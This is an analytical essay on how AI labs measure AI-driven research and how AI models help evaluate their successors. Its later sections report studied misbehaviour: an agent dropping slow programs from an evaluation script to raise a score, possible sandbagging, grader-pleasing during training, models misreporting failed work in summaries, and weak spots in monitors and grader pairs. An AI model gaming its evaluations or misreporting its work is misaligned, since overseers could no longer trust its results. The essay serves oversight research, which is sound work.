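| Over 90% | Anthropic's code, with scripts and experiments (The Decoder) | Leadership's estimate |
| Over 80% | Code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, May 2026 (The Next Web) | Company data |
| 30% | Fixes to Linux kernel code over six months old, July to September 2026 (Beale) | Contributors' declarations |
| 10% | Changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle (Linux Stans) | Contributors' declarations |
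| 6% | Commits in 1,226 open-source projects, June 2025 to August 2026 (Horikawa and colleagues) | Agents' tags and accounts |

Anthropic's engineers surely use AI more than the average open-source volunteer, but the table can't show how much of the difference is real. The top two rows measure code and the others measure changes, and the lower three omit any AI use that nobody declared or tagged.

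Outsiders can roughly check the 80% against another figure from Anthropic, which reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the new total, the 20% written by people would be 1.6 times as much as they wrote in 2024. That seems unlikely at a company where one engineer hadn't written any code for five months. At 90%, people would be writing 0.8 times as much as in 2024. Claude's share may be well over 80%, or the company's records may credit people with code that they pasted or autocompleted. The two figures may also cover slightly different code, and only Anthropic has the data to tell which explanations are right.

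People have disputed the 90% figure mainly for what it implies about productivity. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed judging such claims by what people commit to the relevant repositories. The writer guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that good teams hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit, and would be surprised by a gain of less than fourfold if 90% of committed code really came from AI.

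The share alone is compatible with either view. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100 while an agent adds 900, or she might write ten while the agent writes 90. The agent's share is 90% in both cases, but total output rises tenfold in the first and stays the same in the second. Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output with the company's Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. This seems to support the reader's view more than the Redwood writer's, though it rests on people's estimates of their own output. The reader may also have equated quality with value too quickly, because a well-written script can still be one that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

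The share of lines written by AI contains even less information about who made the decisions. In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, posted changes to make the kernel read files faster. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes a report that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. AI wrote almost all the lines, but Torvalds directed the solution and chose the problem, which several developers had already tried to solve without ideal results. In the evaluation script, by contrast, the agent changed the score by deciding to drop the slow programs, which took one line out of 500.

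Tags can record a little more about what an AI contributed. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's patch, described how he had taught an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which at least separates design from writing the code. But the agent fills in the list itself, so a reader has to trust both the agent's description of its own part and the programmer who leaves it in place. Measuring who leads the research, rather than who writes the code, raises further problems.

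### How close this comes to a wage statement

Coding agents produce logs in much the same way that an employer produces wage statements from payroll records it needs anyway. The logs are far more detailed than a yearly total of wages. Programmers also don't have to remember anything, which removes much of the honest error found in researchers' declarations.

A commit tag resembles an entry on Denmark's pre-filled tax return, but less closely once it leaves the tool. The tax office still has the employer's statement if a taxpayer deletes her wages, but maintainers have nothing to compare a commit with if a programmer deletes its tag, because the tool's supplier doesn't send them its log. Suppliers do seem to like the publicity of a default tag, which gives them more reason to report AI use in commits than to report it to a journal. They still let customers turn the tag off, presumably because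 some customers insist.

A lab can use the log to check its employees' declarations almost as well as a tax authority can use wage statements to check reported income, especially if the lab requires everyone to use the same tools and keep the tags on. The log would still miss code that a researcher copied from another company's chatbot, but a lab can restrict such chatbots on its own computers. For internal checks, the lab could largely stop asking researchers to declare which code AI wrote, and ask only about what the log can't show, such as how carefully they read the code.

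When the lab reports to the public, the same log is closer to a self-report, because the lab owns the tool, keeps the log and decides what counts as written by AI. It could change its figure by several points by reclassifying scripts or edited lines, and outsiders would have no other record to check the figure against. For the log to work as a third-party report, someone outside the lab would need a copy before the lab could edit it, along with the rules for turning it into a percentage.

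## Do AI labs' reports on AI-built AI survive checking?

Counting AI-written code leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to cover that work too. It built the index from its own records, so outsiders again had nothing to compare it with. But from August to October, the nonprofit evaluator METR had staff at the company examining how much its research had sped up. Their findings are probably the best test so far of a lab's account of its own automation.

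### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (almost full autonomy). The distinction between AL3, which Anthropic calls collaboration, and AL4, which it describes as led by AI, matters a lot. "Led" overstates the AI's role at AL4, since a person still decides what the agent should do and supervises the work.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories and subcategories, 378 of them at the finest level. Anthropic then used its own model, Claude, to investigate how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to judge the level of automation.

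In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the research was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so most of it was at AL3, with people still directing the AI closely.

A fairly modest increase in AI's average share of the work could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. As an invented example, suppose AI's share of the effort varies between tasks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a task counts as AI-led once AI does 80% of it. If the average share is 60%, AI leads 0.6% of tasks. At an average of 75% it leads 27%, and at 90% it leads 89%. Any index that counts how much work has passed a threshold can stay near zero for a long time and then climb very fast.

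This makes the index risky to extrapolate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecast that Benjamin Todd made by extrapolating Anthropic's data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Todd predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The first prediction continues a trend that the index has measured, but the second requires people to stop supervising, and the index contains no example of that yet.

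The share also depends on what counts as a unit of work. If staff do 100 tasks a week and AI leads 26 of them, the share is 26%. If agents then make those 26 so easy that staff request three times as many of them, AI leads 78 of 152 tasks, or 51%, without having gained any new abilities. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would lower the share, because people spend few hours on the tasks that AI leads.

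Slack and internal documents record a company's work unevenly. People write much more about problems than about routine jobs, so the sample may contain too few of the tasks that agents finish without trouble. It may also lack decisions that managers made in person. The February figure is weaker still if, as seems likely, Anthropic calculated it afterwards from tasks it had collected in July.

Anthropic expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. The same report also shows how Anthropic divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during a single week in July, and the company warns against reading too much into those figures. As IT之家 explains, safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share does not necessarily mean a small effort.

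The report's figures on oversight are precise but hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Other software examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely notices when they do. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's equivalent system during a three-week exercise, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this.

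### What OpenAI counts as success

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI instead estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It had an AI agent classify past sessions and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

OpenAI left out every task whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain, which can change a success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 20 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The uncertain tasks are probably not typical, because it is usually much easier to tell whether an agent has fixed a crash than whether it has correctly explained a strange result.

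The September rates also include tasks that agents completed only because a person stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks overall, they would have completed fewer than 30% unaided. In November, OpenAI instead estimated success without human help, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves models. Using the two reports to judge whether agents had improved would therefore mean comparing assisted work with unassisted work.

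OpenAI announced in September, based on its own measurements, that it had met its goal from the previous autumn of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wrote the definition, set the deadline and judged the result. Its published evidence is compatible with the claim, since an intern also needs supervision, but a stricter examiner might have wanted to know how much steering the longest tasks required.

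Some of OpenAI's more convincing evidence comes from support services that nobody created to measure AI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Counting posts doesn't require anyone to judge how well an agent performed, though OpenAI did choose which channel to show. It also reports that researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but acknowledges that its computing power had grown considerably.

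The same report includes a true figure that, on its own, would have made it look as if OpenAI had cut its research sharply. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Their use of other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so the total hardly changed.

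The two labs' results can't be compared, even though both companies borrowed their methods from Epoch AI. Anthropic used Epoch's automation levels, while OpenAI used Epoch's list of research tasks to sort its agents' output. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the company's AI research, but OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks chosen for agents. A lab that gave agents an easy tenth of its work might report 95% success, while a lab that gave them nearly everything might report 50% and be far more automated.

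### A staff survey and its reviewers

Labs also survey their own staff about how much AI helps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on such a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's size and questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought the company had overlooked a more immediate possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

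One missing answer can matter in a small survey. If 19 of 20 researchers at a lab say a model could not replace a junior colleague and one leaves the question blank, reporting 20 noes would hide the only person who may have had doubts. Even 20 real noes would be weak evidence of agreement across the company, because a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of being unanimous when one researcher in ten disagrees.

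METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, although it did not find the published argument sufficient. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas.

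Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published one review of the version it had received and another based on the changes it expected, and told readers to refer to the first. METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and more fine-grained answer options, along with evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk report relied heavily on nonpublic material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

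METR learned from a 2025 trial to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. It randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer tells us how AI affects developers' speed, but the trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them at all. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers. METR also found that many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI, even for an experiment, which makes a clean comparison harder.

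Outsiders have tried to correct for this when interpreting Anthropic's later surveys. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this could mean Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer considered this very unlikely. A respondent could have truthfully given the same estimate if she meant that she produced four times as many scripts and charts.

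### What METR found at Anthropic

Staff surveys can be wrong because people misjudge themselves, so the obvious check is to look at what the company's research has produced. METR did this between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw training metrics, computing power, staff numbers and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

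Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison depended on when each unreleased model became available to most employees, which no outsider could have known. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have believed that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

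The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look more impressive. The benchmarks alone would be weak evidence for "twice as fast", but METR also relied on other evidence.

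Most of that other evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the outset that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important forecast, but readers cannot examine the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

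METR also made an informed guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

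The published estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic range from about 2 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

| Increase | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Staff's speed at their own work with the best internal model, from informal polls in October 2026 | Brinsa |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| 4 times | Median staff estimate of their own output, March 2026 | Anthropic |
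| About 2 times | Speed at which models improve on well-specified tasks, from all causes | Bot Mutiny |

The top and bottom rows could both be accurate. Suppose a researcher spends five and a half days preparing an experiment and then waits four and a half days for a training run to finish. If AI makes the preparation 12 times faster, it takes about half a day, and the whole cycle takes about five days instead of ten, so her research is twice as fast. The polls were still very loose evidence, as METR recognised, since staff voted by adding emoji to a Slack message.

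Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate the increase in a researcher's effective output. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it. In the simplest version of such a calculation, output depends on code, with a weight of one third, and on everything else. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. A larger weight gives a larger increase. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as lines written before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

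### Just under a factor of two

The clearest difference between what a lab said publicly and what it told an evaluator is a small one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a confidential version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

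The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, but it can matter a great deal under a rule. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research, which seems to lie at roughly a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" too.

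Denmark's self-employed taxpayers also reported a suspicious number of incomes close to the point where a higher rate began. Economists could detect this because they had thousands of returns. Here there is only one estimate from one lab, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic chose its words to stay below a threshold or had an estimate that fell below it. The company let METR read the more candid version, which is evidence against an intent to deceive. But the public saw only the firmer statement and would not have learned about the doubt behind it without METR.

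Anthropic's sentence may even have been correct. If research in October was going at twice its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI was making research about 1.7 times faster (2 / 1.2). The total pace could therefore meet a threshold that AI's own contribution did not. A lab that can decide afterwards which of the two it meant can choose whether to report the threshold as met, even if every number it publishes is accurate.

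### Reasons to exaggerate or play down

Labs have several reasons to exaggerate how much AI contributes to their research. Investors may pay more for a company whose models are helping to build their successors, and ambitious researchers may prefer to work there. High figures can also support a political argument, as they did for both OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its September report the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic introduced its index by saying that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development.

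There is little evidence that they inflated the figures, though. OpenAI disclosed in the same report that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July and that it had paused some training as a result, which a purely promotional report would probably have left out. Anthropic publicly discounted its own eightfold increase in code. METR's check also moved outside opinion towards Anthropic's account. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, which was closer to METR's estimate than the sceptics' expectations were.

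Labs have the strongest reasons to understate a figure when it is near a threshold, because a higher one could bring new safeguards, delay a model or attract a regulator. The best evidence of this is the wording of the August risk report, but that is only one case. Labs also have commercial secrets to protect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on these grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same one.

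METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which is one of the three things the company reports about itself. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so the published division remains a self-report. METR's work also supports the 26% only indirectly. One would expect faster progress if AI were doing more of the research, but faster progress doesn't establish how much of it AI is doing.

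A lab can also shape the impression it gives by choosing a measure to suit the document. In an essay about AI building itself, Anthropic reported eight times as much code and a fourfold gain in output. In a risk report, where a large figure might have meant that it had crossed a threshold, it reported a speedup of less than twofold. These figures measure different things, and each was arguably relevant where it appeared. But someone who read only the essay would have a very different idea of Anthropic's progress from someone who read only the risk report. Because all the figures may be accurate, an auditor who checked each one separately could find no errors and miss this difference.

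## What changes when AI models help evaluate their successors?

If a lab misstates how much of its code AI writes, it misleads the public about its progress. A mistake in a safety test can do more damage, because the lab relies on the result when it decides whether to release a model. Labs now give much of this testing to AI models, usually ones related to the model being tested. In at least one case, the model worked on its own tests.

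### The model that debugged its own tests

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model "extensively" to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation software sets the tasks, runs the answers and records the scores, so changing it can change a result without any change to the model. In one automated test of research ability, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as with Anthropic's standard one.

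Anthropic identified a risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities. It judged this risk not significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations.

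The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because some of the tests for bad goals may have run on software that Opus 4.6 had helped fix. Anthropic's confidence in its training methods isn't circular in this way, but outsiders can't check it. Neither argument addresses ordinary mistakes. The agent that raised the score by dropping the slow programs from the evaluation script didn't need a hidden goal to do so.

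At least one important decision depended little on this software. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. The model's scores on most tests were already too high to rule this out easily, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could do the job. METR later pointed out faults in the survey, but none of them came from bugs in the testing code.

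Anthropic's disclosure is one paragraph long. It doesn't name the tests that Opus 4.6 worked on, and a reader can't tell how many changes the model made, whether anyone read them, or whether any scores changed afterwards. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the card was "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". That may be too strong, since a separate internal team reviewed the findings on dangerous abilities and the chief executive took part in the final decision. But they were reading conclusions, and could easily have missed an error in the testing code.

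OpenAI disclosed something very similar in the same week, when it announced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself" and wrote that staff had used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose its evaluation results. Anthropic presented this kind of help as a risk, while OpenAI presented it as an achievement. Apparently neither company expected to lose much by admitting it, but that could change if a regulator began to treat evaluations done with AI help as less credible.

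Anthropic's system cards are more detailed than most. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare and about contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. A lab with a less detailed card may rely on AI evaluators just as heavily.

### From writing the test to reviewing the report

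By May 2026, Anthropic was using Claude models at every stage of an evaluation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the work in enough detail to show what each stage involved and what a reader would need to know to judge it.

| Stage | What AI did in the tests of Opus 4.8 | What a useful disclosure would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Turned about 1,300 mostly handwritten descriptions into full scenarios | Who chose the cases, and which cases someone left out |
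| Running them | Played the user and made up the results of tools, in about 2,600 sessions | Sessions that failed or that staff repeated, and any changes a model made to the software |
| Grading answers | Scored each session on several dozen traits | How often the grader misses a fault that people know is there |
| Summarising results | Condensed several hundred thousand records of training | How often people compared a summary with the original |
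| Reviewing the report | Compared a draft with staff's internal discussions | The reviewer's instructions, its full findings and what the lab changed |

In Anthropic's main test of behaviour, an "investigator" model receives a handwritten description of a situation and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. It can pretend to be a user, invent the output of a tool, or rewind the conversation and try again. Because the investigator improvises, the descriptions only partly determine how hard the test is, and an unimaginative investigator could make a bad model look good. Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training, and reported that their results generally agreed.

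AI grading can direct human attention to a small number of cases. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to check whether Opus 4.8 had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which a model might do to avoid new restrictions. Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts (full records of what a model did in a session), and five scored above the limits Anthropic had set. A researcher looked at those five and found no clear case of deliberate failure.

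Any case the grader missed would be among the other 775. If a researcher also read 100 of those, picked at random, and found nothing wrong, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 775 contained a fault she would recognise. This would take a few days at most, and the result would fit in one sentence of a system card.

Anthropic used tools based on Opus 4.7 to review how Opus 4.8 had behaved during training. The tools summarised the transcripts and then rated each summary for surprising or worrying conduct. If a summary leaves out the worrying conduct, even a good grader will miss it. Several researchers read some of the summaries and related transcripts, which is a real check, but the system card's description of this stage doesn't give the number they compared or the proportion of summaries that were misleading.

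For the last stage, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the company's own account of the tests, first for Opus 4.7 in April. According to All Things How, the review noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

The review for Opus 4.8 was more useful because Anthropic also published the reviewer's instructions. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion about the assessment, and was instructed to look for important concerns that the draft left out. It found no false statements, but objected that the draft was too confident in concluding that Opus 4.8's habit of speculating about its graders had not affected its behaviour, because no evaluation had specifically tested for this. Anthropic agreed that it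 would ideally have had better measurements.

Unlike an outsider with only the published card, a reviewer with access to private discussions could catch the kind of gap METR found in the August risk report, where the public wording was firmer than the confidential estimate. But Anthropic chose the model as reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish its answer. Anthropic had also asked it to leave out competitively sensitive information, so the published review would omit any problem involving such information.

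### Why labs use AI evaluators anyway

The best argument for AI evaluators is that they can read far more than people can. If Anthropic sampled 300,000 training transcripts and a person needed five minutes for each, one full-time employee would take about 12 years to read them. The company's whole assessment of Opus 4.8's alignment used somewhat more than a hundred hours of expert time. Without AI, it would have had to leave nearly all of the transcripts unread.

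Reading many transcripts matters most when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic found that in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, even when this conflicted with the task's purpose. Someone who read 500 episodes at random would have had only a 39% chance of seeing a case. A set of 300,000 episodes would contain about 300 cases, enough to sort into types and track through training. Anthropic considers this the most concerning trend it saw while training the model, and it would probably have been hard to recognise from a few hundred transcripts.

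AI evaluators also leave better records. When a human expert decides that a transcript is harmless, usually only the verdict is kept. A lab can keep everything an AI grader received and wrote, and can give the same transcripts to a different grader a year later. It can also repeat the whole evaluation with one instruction changed, whereas a human reviewer would remember the transcripts from the first time.

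These are reasons to use AI evaluators and to disclose their use properly, since the records already exist. A lab could draw mostly on its own logs to report which model graded a test, under what instructions, and how often people overruled it. People would then do better to spend their time on the cases they can't settle from the logs.

### Two graders with the same blind spot

A second grader helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 transcripts that each contain a fault, and each of two graders misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second grader catches 90 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, so only ten (1%) get past both. If they make identical mistakes, the second grader catches none of them, and 100 (10%) get through, the same number as with one grader.

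Real graders will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then

share of faults missed by both = 1% + 9% × ρ

If two graders each miss 10% of the faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the faults, more than five times as many as independent graders would. Two graders may agree often because both are good or because they share a weakness. Anthropic's report that its two investigators generally agreed is therefore only mildly reassuring, as both were Claude models.

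Related models may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and the same company trains them towards the same idea of good behaviour. If that training left Opus 4.7 unable to recognise a certain kind of shortcut as wrong, Opus 4.8 may well take the shortcut and Opus 4.7 may well approve it. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to score about 1,000 conversations for how closely Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that a model that reasons like its grader may get good marks for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

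Outright favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. Anthropic had its models rate transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable acts such as misleading the user. It sometimes told the models that the agent was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's AI. Opus 4.7 was more lenient when it believed the agent was Claude, by up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, puts the bias of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 below 0.2 points and reports clearer favouritism in Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

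Anthropic took these measurements on its own models, and they cover only the effect of a label. The transcripts were the same whichever AI the grader thought had produced them, so a fault that no Claude model recognises would not have affected the result. A bias towards Claude would have little effect on how Claude models rank against each other, since it would raise all their scores. It matters more when Anthropic compares Claude with competitors or claims that a score is good enough on its own.

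Research on models from many companies suggests that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

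So borrowing a competitor's model as a grader would probably help, but less than a fully independent grader would. These studies used ordinary questions with known answers, and shared errors might be more or less common in judgments about honesty or safety. A lab could measure this by planting known faults in transcripts and counting how many each grader misses and how many both miss. If each grader misses 100 out of 1,000 planted faults and 55 of those are the same ones, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Labs could usefully include this correlation in system cards, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

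Two reviews by the same model can be even less independent. While preparing the review of the Opus 4.8 assessment, Anthropic found that Claude would come across its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and write a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid such material. Human reviewers also copy earlier reports, but a lab that uses one model for several checks has to watch for this every time.

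Even if the errors were completely independent, a Claude grader would not give Anthropic a third-party report. In taxation, an employer reports wages directly to the tax office from its own records, whereas a grader model's verdict is based only on what the lab provides and goes back to the lab. If the lab dislikes the verdict, it can rewrite the instructions or choose another model, and outsiders may never hear of the first attempt. The same applies to a competitor's model if the lab runs it.

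### A model's report on its own work

Much of what a lab knows about its own research now first comes from AI agents' summaries of the work they did. Models have sometimes misdescribed their work, so researchers have started measuring how often this happens and training models not to do it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model sees the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because some tests failed or a requested feature is missing. A simulated user then asks for a summary without asking about problems, and sometimes adds that the work looks great. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview misled the user in 27.6% of these cases and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. It calls this a fivefold drop, but a drop from 27.6% to 3.7% is more than sevenfold, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Digital Applied (2026) reports 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5, which came out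 soon after Opus 4.8.

Another test resembles the evaluation script problem. The model has to analyse data using code that mishandles a few bad entries, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero. Earlier models often noticed the problem and reported the resulting number anyway, but Opus 4.8 never did.

This is impressive progress, but Anthropic describes these tests as simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they are shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. In the summary test, the model was also describing a session that Anthropic had written into its history, not one it had carried out, and reporting someone else's failed test is arguably easier than reporting one's own. Even a rate as low as 3.7% would leave 370 summaries a week that didn't mention a failure, if a lab's agents had 10,000 sessions a week with a failure worth mentioning.

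OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, a model writes a second report, the confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, an AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer. In terms of the tax model, this removes the penalty for disclosure. A model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it, much as an author would lose nothing by declaring AI use if referees had to score her paper before seeing the declaration.

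OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke its instructions, then ran it through tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because that figure counts all sessions, the share of misconduct that stays hidden is higher. If, hypothetically, the model misbehaved in 20% of sessions, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI also found that training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, since the model often confessed before it had any such training.

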